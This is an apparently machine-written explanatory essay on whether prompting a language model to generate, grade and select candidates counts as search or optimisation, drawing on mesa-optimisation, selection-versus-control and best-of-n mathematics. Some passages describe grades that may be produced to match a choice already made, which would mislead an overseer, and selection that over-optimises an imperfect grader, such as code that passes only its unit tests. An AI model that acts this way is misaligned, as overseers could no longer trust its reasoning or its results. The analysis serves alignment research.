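# Does Asking a Language Model to Generate, Grade and Select Amount to Search or Optimisation?

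## The procedure and the question

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and users direct it with ordinary instructions. One common instruction is to list several options, rate each against a criterion, and choose the best. Somebody naming a café might ask for ten names, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy each is to remember, and a winner. Programmers also build this sequence into software that calls a model many times. Generate-grade-select is a convenient label for the procedure.

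Asking a language model to generate candidates, grade them and select one resembles what computer scientists call search (going through possibilities to find one that meets a criterion) or optimisation (finding the possibility that scores highest). Whether it is either is less clear, because every step, including the grading, may be just more text from the same model.

### Where the candidates come from

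Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure outside the network then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) survey such procedures in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. They write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These probabilities over whole answers, before any selection, make up the model's base distribution.

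Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so asking the same question eight times should, in principle, give eight copies of one answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it can produce different candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The program divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range.

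### Three forms of the procedure

In the one-context form, the model lists, grades and chooses within a single written answer. The candidates are lines of text in the context, which is everything the network reads on each forward pass. The criterion is a phrase in the user's request, together with the network's interpretation of it. No rule outside the network determines the choice, so a model that has written a 9 beside the fourth café name and a 7 beside the others can still recommend a different one. The model samples its recommendation token by token, like the rest of the answer, and the grades affect it only to the extent that training has taught the network to make its recommendations agree with its grades. Each candidate after the first also depends on the earlier ones. The network reads the first six names when it generates the seventh, which may help it avoid repetition or may lead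 it to produce variations on the first idea.

In the separate-samples form, a program sends the same prompt n times in independent calls, then passes the answers to a grader. The grader may be the same model under a new prompt, a different model, a network trained to score answers, or ordinary software. For example, in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled many solutions at a positive temperature and then applied a verifier suited to the task, such as unit tests, which run a candidate program and compare its output with the expected one. In the version called best-of-n, every candidate gets a number and a line of code selects the highest, so the choice always follows the grades.

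However, separate samples do not guarantee this. Welleck and colleagues illustrate their survey with a short theorem-proving program that prompts a model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, pastes all ten into one prompt and has the model pick the best. The program holds the candidates, but the only criterion is the word "best", no candidate receives a grade, and the choice is again generated text. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) helps to analyse such hybrids by separating the roles that a prompt can assign to the model (proposing an action, evaluating a state, predicting what an action would lead to) from the control program that decides what to keep and what to expand. In the theorem example, the control program only collects the proofs, and the model chooses among them.

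The third form is a loop, in which the results of one round shape the next. *Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) compares ways a neural network might implement search. One is "babble and prune", which generates options at random, evaluates them, and uses the best to focus the next round of generation. A program or a growing context stores the survivors. The criterion applies in every round, and the rule of choice has to determine both which candidates advance and when to stop. A loop differs from best-of-n with a larger n because earlier grades shift the distribution that later candidates come from, whereas in best-of-n every sample comes from the same base distribution. Self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, is a loop with one candidate. Often it involves no choice between drafts and just returns the last one.

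### Eight answers to one sum

If the answers are short enough to compare, a program can choose among samples without grading any of them. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method as self-consistency, prompt the model to write out its reasoning, sample several such answers, and count the conclusions while ignoring the reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

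Suppose a model works out 47 + 38 + 26 eight times and gets 111, 101, 111, 121, 110, 111, 101 and 113. Majority voting returns the correct total, 111, even though only three of the eight answers are right, because the five wrong ones are split among four values. If the 121 and the 110 had both been 101, the result of carrying one instead of two, there would be four votes for 101, three for 111 and one for 113, and majority voting would return a wrong answer. If these shares reflect how often the model gives each answer, more samples won't help, because they make the vote more likely to return 101. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, but for any single problem that can hold only where the right answer is also the model's most frequent one.

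The same guide treats majority voting as equivalent to best-of-n, with the vote serving as an implicit score. This is a loose use of "score", because the vote only counts how many samples agree. That count reflects the base distribution, and no step compares a candidate with a standard of correctness. Majority voting also requires that different samples can give the same answer. Wang and colleagues restrict it to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. If a model generated ten café names, each would normally get one vote.

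Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct. Both versions of the sum count as covered, because 111 appears in each. Researchers who test models on programming problems know the measure as pass@k, where k is the number of samples. Having drawn N samples and found C of them correct, Brown and colleagues estimate coverage for a smaller budget of k by asking how often a random k of the N would include a correct one:

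pass@k = 1 − (ways to pick k from the N − C wrong samples) ÷ (ways to pick k from all N)

For the eight answers above, with three correct, this gives 37.5% for one sample and 1 − 10/28, or about 64%, for two. For six or more samples it gives 100%, because only five of the answers are wrong.

Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence some non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, but a correct candidate still has to be selected. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the candidate actually chosen. If 90 sums out of 100 have a correct answer somewhere among eight samples, and the vote returns the correct one for 70, the gap is 20 percentage points. A calculator would close this gap completely, but it would also make the model unnecessary. Formal proofs and computer programs are more interesting cases, because an outside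 check, meaning feedback that does not rest on a model's judgement, can be far easier to run than the candidate was to produce. On mathematical word problems, where they had no such check to choose with, Brown and colleagues found that the gap widened as they drew more samples.

### A forum comment that states the question

Hudson's post appeared on February 14, 2024, on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The post is about internal search, in which the candidates and their assessments exist only in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A commenter, silentbob, replied that language models can already carry out two very different kinds of search, neither of which is hidden.

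Silentbob's first example is next-token prediction, because the model evaluates all the tokens at every step and ends up with the most probable one. This describes greedy decoding better than sampling, which often picks a token other than the most probable one. Even greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with an answer of probability 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. Probability is also a doubtful way to grade answers. Wang and colleagues found that the length-adjusted probabilities a model gave to its own sampled solutions were so close together that they barely separated right solutions from wrong ones. Hudson gave silentbob a different reply, arguing that a network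 would have to search over whole distributions of tokens, and that producing a single distribution does not require search.

The second example is the ten-option prompt, where the search runs across tokens. According to silentbob, current models perform this search "very reliably". It is external search, because the candidates and assessments are written out as text or held by a program around the model. A model that produces ten options, ten ratings and a winner in the right order has reliably produced the format, but the ratings may not have influenced the winner, and the text would look the same either way.

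Silentbob also argued that external search may matter more than the hidden kind. It could already lead to the problems associated with mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Silentbob conceded that systems such as AutoGPT, an early program in which a model set itself subtasks and worked through them, did not yet really work. But if artificial general intelligence were to arrive within a few years, silentbob thought it very likely that search across tokens would enable it, "rather than some hidden 'O(1)' search deeply within the network itself". O(1) describes a computation whose length stays fixed however large the problem is. A forward pass is one example, since it runs through a set number of layers, and Hudson likewise observes that a network can only approximate an open-ended search within one pass. Each further token adds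 another pass, which is a good reason to expect more from search across tokens, but this is an argument about what is possible, and silentbob gave no measurements.

Hudson stayed agnostic about internal search and agreed that external search exists and is much easier to identify, but added that its power is hard to judge without understanding the internals. Two systems could run the same ten-option routine while the network in one proposes ten excellent candidates and the network in the other proposes ten poor ones. The routine would then explain very little of the difference between the systems.

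### Why the answer matters

Hudson explains that researchers look for search inside networks because they hope to identify the goal that drives it and perhaps retarget it, which means giving the process a new goal while leaving the model's abilities intact. External search seems to allow both with almost no effort. An overseer can read which options the system considered and how it rated them, and can redirect the search by changing a phrase in the prompt. This assumes that the written grades determine which option is selected. If the network's choice is fixed early and the ratings are then produced to match it, the record will mislead the overseer.

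Selecting by grade is risky when the grade is imperfect. Welleck and colleagues distinguish what a user would find acceptable, a reward function that stands in for it, and a scoring function that stands in for the reward. Selection uses only the score. Suppose a grader slightly favours a confident tone. One random sample will be about as confident as the model usually is, but the sample graded highest out of a hundred will tend to be among the most confident, whether or not it is right. Similarly, a program that works only on the three inputs in its unit tests would pass them. Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly on an imperfect grade that true quality levels off or falls. This can happen only if the grades influence the selection, so the same influence that would let an overseer redirect the search also lets a bad criterion distort the results.

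Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the procedure fits a definition of search or optimisation, whether the grades determine the choice, and whether the choice improves the results. Best-of-n with a grader that scores at random has the form of a search, and its grades fully determine the choice, but its results are no better on average than a single sample. A one-context answer might improve for a reason unrelated to grading, because writing out ten options gives the network many more forward passes before it produces the final choice.

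## What definitions of search and optimisation say

Whether generate-grade-select counts as search depends a good deal on the definition of search. *Defining optimization*, a research page on agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and that people tend to feel they can recognise one when they see it.

Papers on language models also differ in what they call search. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) attributes the gains from majority voting and best-of-n to active search across several answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classifies methods that choose from a fixed set of candidates as selection. It uses "search" only for methods that explore lines of reasoning while the model is still working on its answer, such as beam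 search, which extends several partial answers step by step and drops the weakest. The two papers differ over the definition of search rather than over what the programs do. The survey's definition is stricter because it requires grades to influence what the model generates next, which they don't do in best-of-n.

### Generating and testing

Early artificial intelligence researchers described problem solving as generate-and-test. A problem consists of a generator of possible solutions and a test that any actual solution would pass, and solving it means generating something that passes. For the equation 7x + 3 = 4x + 18, a crude generator proposes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the test substitutes each number until x = 5 gives 38 on both sides. A better generator subtracts 4x and 3 from both sides, divides by 3, and proposes only 5. Rearranging involves hardly any search, because the rules of algebra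 exclude the wrong answers before they are tested.

Researchers in this tradition concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the 1970s searched up to a million branches, while grandmasters rarely explored more than a hundred, because most of the moves they thought of were worth considering.

Sampling computer programs and running unit tests on them is a clear case of generate-and-test. The café request fits a little less exactly, because the names are ranked by rating, not marked as pass or fail. Best-of-n also ranks its candidates, though, and excluding both would be pedantic. Majority voting has a generator but no test, and a single forward pass has no separate test either. Training has made the network a selective generator, much as algebra made the generator selective in the equation example.

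### An objective inside the system

AI safety researchers usually start from a stricter definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any algorithm, so the only optimiser is the person who searched for a good way to hold water. Likewise, an image classifier makes few errors because training searched for weights that make few errors. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define and that this definition is deliberately mechanistic.

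Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser. If the network it finds is itself an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose among outputs its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the objective used in training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it is in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. The behavioural objective is whatever an observer would infer from the system's conduct. Every system has one, including things that are not optimisers, such as a brick.

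Best-of-n easily meets most of the definition. The samples form the space, the grader is an explicit objective function that the program can call, and the program picks the sample with the highest score. The word "internally" is harder to satisfy, because the search happens within the combined system of program and model but outside the model itself. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) similarly describes rewards in search at the time of use as an external and temporary guide for a single task. In its formula, the best plan maximises the external rewards collected along the way plus a heuristic score from the frozen model, so the objective lies partly inside the model and partly outside it.

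In the one-context form, the space is the list of ten names. The phrase "easy to remember" states a criterion, but only the network can turn a café name into a number, so the objective function is explicitly represented only if the phrase and the network are counted together, which seems fair. The clause about looking for high scorers may not be met at all, because the model's recommendation need not follow its ratings. Someone who saw only the memorable names it recommended might infer that the model was maximising memorability, and it would have this behavioural objective whether or not the ratings had any effect.

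For one forward pass, the definition gives no verdict without an examination of the network's internals.

Even if a prompted routine met every clause of the definition, it would not make the model a mesa-optimiser, because training has to have found the search, and here the user specified both the routine and the criterion. The case would be closer if training led a model to list and grade options without being asked, because the base optimiser would then have found a search that runs through text. It is also unclear how much the label matters. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

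### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski responds to Hubinger and colleagues' definition by arguing that "optimiser" covers two very different kinds of thing. A selection process can produce any element of a space of possibilities, gets direct feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only by its final output. Trying one option does not change how good the others are. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. The missile cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns are available later. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes selection but excludes control. Demski thinks this is not obviously the right choice, since a plant achieves complicated things without any apparent search.

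According to Demski, the most basic selection process is a filter that accepts some elements and rejects others. It allows only one iteration, so it has far less power to optimise than natural selection, which repeats. Best-of-n is almost exactly this kind of filter. The feedback may be imperfect when the grader is a model, but Demski also counts processes with imperfect feedback as selection, including the game-tree search in chess programs.

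*Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests a way to see how little a filter adds. A process that finds one solution in a space of 2^N candidates has done N bits of optimisation, and we can ask which steps supplied those bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2^156 possible ten-token answers. Choosing one of eight samples supplies three bits. Most of the remaining narrowing, from arbitrary strings to plausible answers, happened before the model graded anything.

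The one-context form is also a filter if the ratings determine which name is chosen. Earlier names influence which names the model generates next, but they do not make a later name easier or harder to remember, so the list still works as a set of options to select from. Earlier names might also affect the ratings, which would be a fault in the feedback.

Ordinary generation looks more like control. The model commits to each token, later tokens have to follow from it, and the model produces one answer without going back to try others. Demski notes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. A chess program plays one game and can't take back its moves, but it examines many possible moves before making each one. A chatbot that privately grades ten replies before sending one has the same structure, since the conversation is a control problem and choosing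 the reply is selection.

When the loop repeats, the search also contains what Demski would see as a small control problem, because choosing which survivor to develop next uses up a limited budget and cannot be undone. Self-refinement resembles gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, in that it repeatedly modifies one candidate and only the last version matters. But gradient descent follows the slope of the objective, while a model's rewrite may have little to do with its criticism of the previous version.

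Demski considered the distinction between selection and control unfinished, and wondered at the end whether it separates types of object or types of analysis. For example, a chess program is a controller if we analyse how it plays against an opponent, and a selection process if we analyse its game tree.

### Reaching a target despite disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by where it ends up, whatever algorithm it uses. Such a system tends to move from anywhere in a broad region, its basin of attraction, towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

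One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, measures how far the square of the guess is from 2, and nudges the guess repeatedly in the direction that reduces the error. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps start to correct it and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (The basin has edges here too: a guess of −1 would lead this program to −1.414.)

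This suggests testing generate-grade-select by interfering with it. If one of eight samples turns into gibberish, best-of-n will normally discard it and return something almost as good as before. If the interference changes a grade, the program may return the gibberish, and no later step will correct the error. The system therefore recovers only from corrupted samples, and only if the corruption happens before grading. A loop recovers better, because even if all its surviving candidates are replaced with poor ones after the third round, later rounds can improve them, as long as the grader works and enough rounds remain. Of the language-model procedures, the loop most resembles the square-root program.

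In the one-context form, Flint's definition cannot establish that a written search produced the choice, because a system can meet the definition by reaching its target in any way. Suppose someone edits the text halfway through, changing the rating of the best café name from 9 to 2. If the model then recommends a different name, its ratings evidently affect the choice, but the system has failed to recover from the disturbance. If it still recommends the same name, the system has recovered, but the written rating did not decide the choice.

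Flint does not count a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an optimising system, and a single forward pass of a language model seems to fall outside the definition too. But *Searching for Search* points out that a face-identifying network narrows a vast range of noisy images, layer by layer, to one prediction. Few people would call this the worrying kind of optimisation, and the essay reports that this made it hard to convert Flint's definition into one about what happens inside a network.

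A definition in terms of targets also covers some very simple things, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak degree of optimisation. *Defining optimization* also accepts it, and says the more interesting cases involve agents.

### Solving the case at hand

A further distinction concerns when the work takes place. Direct optimisation computes an answer to the problem in front of it. Given a problem x and a reward function R, it looks for

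a* = the answer a that maximises R(x, a).

A chess program that builds a new tree of moves for every position works like this. Amortised optimisation does its work in advance. Training takes many problems x₁, x₂, … with good answers a₁, a₂, … and finds the weights φ that minimise the average error of a function f_φ:

φ* = the weights φ that minimise the average of Error(aᵢ, f_φ(xᵢ)).

A new problem x then requires only one evaluation of f at x. The term "amortised" comes from accounting, and it applies here because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many answers that each need little. Next-token training is amortised in this sense, and existing text supplies the answers.

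Developers can use the same reward model for amortised or direct optimisation. They can train a language model with it until a single answer tends to score well, which is amortised, or leave the language model unchanged, sample many answers for each request and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct. Best-of-n is therefore a hybrid, with amortised proposals and a direct choice among them. The direct part is small, because it maximises R over only n samples, not all possible answers. With increasing computing power, a direct optimiser can in principle find behaviour nobody has seen before. Best-of-n can produce that behaviour only if the base distribution gives it some probability and the program draws enough samples.

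Calling a single forward pass amortised describes how the network was trained. It leaves open whether the trained function contains a direct optimiser, since the best way to predict good answers might be to work them out. A pass of fixed length allows little branching or backtracking, so a large tree search inside one looks unlikely. However, nobody has shown that direct optimisation needs recurrence or explicit branching, and feed-forward networks can compute a very large range of functions. A model's skill at imitating people who plan does not show that it contains a direct optimiser, because many learned shortcuts could together produce the same text.

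### A goal that somebody can replace

Some researchers object that describing search as listing and grading options misrepresents it. They define general-purpose search as anything that takes in a goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. A route-finding algorithm such as A*, for example, accepts any two points on a map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento, and uses straight-line distance to decide which of them to work on, rather than listing complete routes and scoring them. People planning a shopping trip do something similar when they find a free hour first and choose the shop afterwards.

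In each of these cases, the goal can be replaced. *Searching for Search* argues that a general-purpose algorithm must take its target as an input, because otherwise it could not handle new problems, or even its own subproblems. Flint calls this property retargetability and measures it by how small a change is needed to give the system a new target. A robot that moves vases is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it put the vase somewhere else, but a ball in a valley is not.

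Generate-grade-select is very retargetable, since a new phrase in the prompt or a new grader is enough to redirect it. A plain request is very retargetable too. A user who asks for one memorable café name, with no list or ratings, has also supplied a goal from a wide range and received something that serves it. By this definition, listing ten options is incidental, and if the model searches at all, it may search just as much when it answers directly. Critics object that the definition includes nearly every way of solving problems, even looking the answer up in a table, and the café example gives them some support. Defenders reply that a table works only for the problems somebody put into it.

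### Where the system ends

Several of these verdicts depend on what counts as part of the system. The weights alone define a fixed function from text to next-token probabilities. They store no candidates or grades between passes, so any search by the weights alone would have to happen within a single pass. If the system also includes the text written so far, later passes can read the candidates and ratings in that text, and the system can carry out a search that no single pass contains. If it includes a surrounding program as well, the selection rule can be a line of code, and the whole system can satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition even if the network inside it only produces good guesses.

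Which of these boundaries to use depends on the question. The program should be included when asking whether a deployed product will select strongly for a bad criterion. But watching the product select reveals very little about whether the weights contain a goal, so the program should be left out when asking that.

Published terminology makes it easy to confuse search over written candidates with search inside the model's activations. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) calls best-of-n internal because all its tokens come from frozen weights and a fixed prompt. It reserves "external" for cases where an instrument outside the model, such as a test runner, examines the output and the result influences the next attempt. Best-of-n with unit tests fits neither category neatly, because the test runner is outside the model but only helps to choose among finished attempts. *TSLM* (2026) uses "internalised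 search" for a model that writes out a whole tree of possible solutions in one generation, in contrast to a program that samples separate paths. In both cases the candidates are readable text, so neither is evidence of a search hidden in the activations.

Widening the boundary of the system can also mean that it no longer counts as optimisation. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* observed that a search works within a model of the world, and if that model is wrong, the system may find plans that look excellent but achieve nothing. A language model that always returns the business plan it rates highest is a selection process. But if its ratings are unrelated to which plans succeed, the business and the model together are not an optimising system for profit.

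### Does predicting a token amount to search?

Next-token prediction resembles search in that the vocabulary is a space of possibilities and each token gets a score, so silentbob's claim that it is already a kind of search has some merit. But the score estimates how likely the token is to come next, not how well it serves the user's criterion, and the network computes it without trying anything out. In the usual design, the last step compares one internal vector with a stored vector for each token and produces all the scores together. If that were enough for search, an image classifier that scores a thousand labels would be searching too.

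The network also does not maximise anything when it produces the scores. Greedy decoding, which runs outside the network, picks the token with the highest score, so it is a real but very small selection process that filters single tokens. Later training raises the probability of answers that earned high rewards, so the scores then carry some information about quality. Even then, as *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* notes, greedy decoding does not guarantee a highly rewarded answer.

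Training did involve maximisation, because gradient descent searched for weights that made the training text probable. The forward pass does not perform that search, just as a bottle cap does not design itself.

### Imitating a person who chooses

A sceptic may say that the model only imitates someone making a choice. Its training text includes many examples of people listing options, weighing them and choosing one, and the model produces more text of that kind.

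The usual reply is that what matters is the function performed. A computer that sorts names by imitating a filing clerk has still sorted them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to take this reply seriously by comparing language models with brains. According to the theory of predictive coding, a brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections in ways that would have improved the prediction. If the theory is right, people who compare two restaurants do so with a brain shaped by prediction, but no one concludes that they aren't really comparing them. What a system learned to predict doesn't determine the processes it uses to make its predictions.

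But the reply works only if "function" means more than producing the right sort of output, which Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap also does. The grades must help produce the choice, so that different grades would have led to a different recommendation. An actor playing the judge in a baking contest may taste every cake and frown at the dry ones, but these reactions don't affect the result because the script names the winner. Best-of-n meets the condition by construction, so the sceptic can only doubt whether the grades mean anything. Experiments are needed to determine whether the one-context form meets it.

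The table below applies each definition to the system that holds the candidates, which is either the model with its text or the model with its program. Verdicts marked "if the grades decide" depend on whether the grades determine which candidate is selected.

| Definition | One forward pass | One-context form | Separate samples with best-of-n | Repeated loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-test | No separate test | Yes, if the grades decide | Yes | Yes, if the grades decide |
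| Internal search on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Open until someone examines the internals | Yes, if the grades decide and the phrase plus the network count as an explicit objective | Yes for model plus program; open for the weights | As for the form that each round uses |
| Selection (Demski) | No, apart from picking a single token | A one-pass filter, if the grades decide | A one-pass filter | Yes, and stronger than a filter, if the grades decide |
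| Optimising system (Flint) | No | Doubtful | Weakly, since it recovers from a bad sample but not from a bad grade | Yes, if later rounds can repair a disturbance |
| Direct or amortised optimisation | Amortised, perhaps with a direct optimiser inside | Amortised proposals; direct choice if the grades decide | Amortised proposals, direct choice | Amortised proposals that earlier direct choices steer, if the grades decide |
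| General-purpose search with a replaceable goal | Open | Yes, but so is a plain request | Yes, within what the model can generate | Yes, with a wider reach |

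## The mathematics of choosing the best of n

Best-of-n is the easiest version of generate-grade-select to analyse, because the candidates are independent and code always picks the one with the highest grade. Simple algebra shows how much this selection changes the base distribution, which is what the model would produce without it.

Suppose that no two answers receive the same grade. Each possible answer then has a percentile u, which is the probability that a single sample from the model would get a lower grade. The percentile of one sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives

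probability under best-of-n = n × uⁿ⁻¹ × probability in the base distribution.

With n = 10, the very best answers become ten times as probable as before, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes almost four times as probable, and a median answer becomes about one-fiftieth as probable. No answer becomes more than n times as probable, so selection cannot produce an answer that the model could not already give.

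The win rate of best-of-n is the chance that the selected answer gets a higher grade than one new sample. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest grade, so the new sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and the selected answer wins with probability n/(n + 1). The win rate is 0.91 for ten samples and 0.99 for a hundred.

These win rates are calculated using the same grader that selected the answer, so even a grader that gave each answer its own fixed random number would produce a win rate of 0.91 at n = 10.

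### How far the distribution moves

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new probability distribution has moved from an old one. It can be estimated by drawing many answers from the new distribution and averaging the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence can be thought of as the evidence a typical answer provides that it came from the selecting procedure rather than from the plain model.

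For best-of-n, the ratio of new to old probability is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among selected answers, ln u averages −1/n. Therefore

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ten samples give 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, or 2.02 bits. A hundred give 3.62 nats, or 5.22 bits.

Researchers track the KL divergence because a small value suggests that selection has left the model's other abilities mostly intact, but it is only a rough guide. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found large differences in response length that their estimates of KL divergence did not reflect.

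Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. In their small example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the grader prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n samples are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the output becomes almost certainly 1, and the divergence approaches ln 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit). It can't go higher, because the probability of a 1 can only double, from 50% to 100%. But the formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps rising. The win rate also falls short of its formula, levelling off at 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win.

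The formula fails here because the samples repeat one another. It is accurate when n times the selected answer's probability under the base model is much less than 1, as with essays, where the model almost never writes the same text twice. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula considerably overstated the divergence even with about twenty samples.

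### Counting optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008 a way to count optimisation in bits that looks similar but gives different numbers. It uses the share of the outcomes a process could have reached that are at least as good as the one it did reach. The number of bits is the number of times the whole set must be halved to get down to that share. If one outcome in eight is at least as good, the result represents three bits of optimisation.

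For best-of-n, we can measure the shares under the base distribution. An answer at percentile u then scores log₂(1/(1 − u)) bits. With ten samples, the selected answer scores 4.2 bits on average, about twice the KL divergence.

| Samples n | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Average Yudkowsky count (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
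| 8 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 7.48 |

Yudkowsky's count measures a single outcome, while KL divergence compares two whole distributions. One sample with no selection gets 1.44 bits on average under Yudkowsky's count, because some samples score well by chance, but its KL divergence is zero. KL divergence also does not depend on which answers are good. A program that returned the worst of ten samples would shift the distribution by the same 2.02 bits as one that returned the best, but its Yudkowsky count would be close to zero.

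The two measures agree for a procedure that reliably reaches a target and does not favour some answers over others among those that meet it. Suppose a program keeps sampling until an answer's grade reaches a cut-off, and a share w of samples would reach it. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is ln(1/w). If the top eighth of answers reach the cut-off, this equals three bits, the same as Yudkowsky's count. Best-of-n has no such cut-off, and the best of ten samples falls below the 75th percentile in about one run in eighteen.

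The earlier figure of three bits for choosing one of eight samples is log₂ n, the information needed to say which sample was chosen. The KL divergence is lower, at 1.74 bits, because only the very best answers become eight times as probable.

### Nearly the best possible choice

Best-of-n comes close to the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, although it never calculates that distribution. To get the ideal distribution, Gui and colleagues multiply each answer's base probability by e^(cu), where the constant c depends on how much divergence is allowed, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-n multiplies by n × uⁿ⁻¹ instead. The two win rates differ by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the ideal distribution would win about 67.6%.

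This result supports calling best-of-n optimisation, at least in the sense that its output nearly solves a well-defined maximisation problem. But the problem includes only the grader's ranking and the drift from the base distribution. Including the amount of computation changes how best-of-n compares with sampling until a grade reaches a cut-off. If the cut-off admits the top tenth of answers, the cut-off method needs ten tries on average and wins 95% of comparisons, against 91% for best-of-10, but its divergence is 2.30 nats rather than 1.40. With a looser cut-off that brought the divergence down to 1.40 nats, it would win only about 88%.

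The result also depends on measuring success by win rate, which ignores how much grades differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers the average grade instead. In one example, a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and grades of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays well below the best average grade achievable at the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50. With few samples, it often moves probability from the worst answer to the middle one, which is hardly better.

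The paper's remedy, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(grade/λ), where λ works like the temperature in token sampling. If three samples have grades of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and λ is 0.2, their probabilities are about 69%, 25% and 6%. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows very large, the probabilities become equal, which restores the base distribution.

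For a fixed λ, as n grows, the output approaches the distribution that maximises the average grade minus λ times the KL divergence, and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Small values of λ require many more samples. With grades between 0 and 1 and ten samples, the paper's bound on the discrepancy is about 0.14 nats at λ = 0.5, but about 550 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful.

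### Training the choice into the weights

Best-of-n generates n samples for every request. Gui and colleagues avoid this by training the model so that a single sample follows the best-of-n distribution. The simplest method is to collect the selected samples and train the model to make them more probable. With unlimited data this would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but in their experiments it improved only marginally on the original model.

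The simple method discards everything except the winner. Gui and colleagues therefore also use the worst of the n samples. For each pair, they compare how much more probable the best answer is than the worst under best-of-n with how much more probable it is in the base distribution. Their algebra shows that the logarithm of this ratio averages

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

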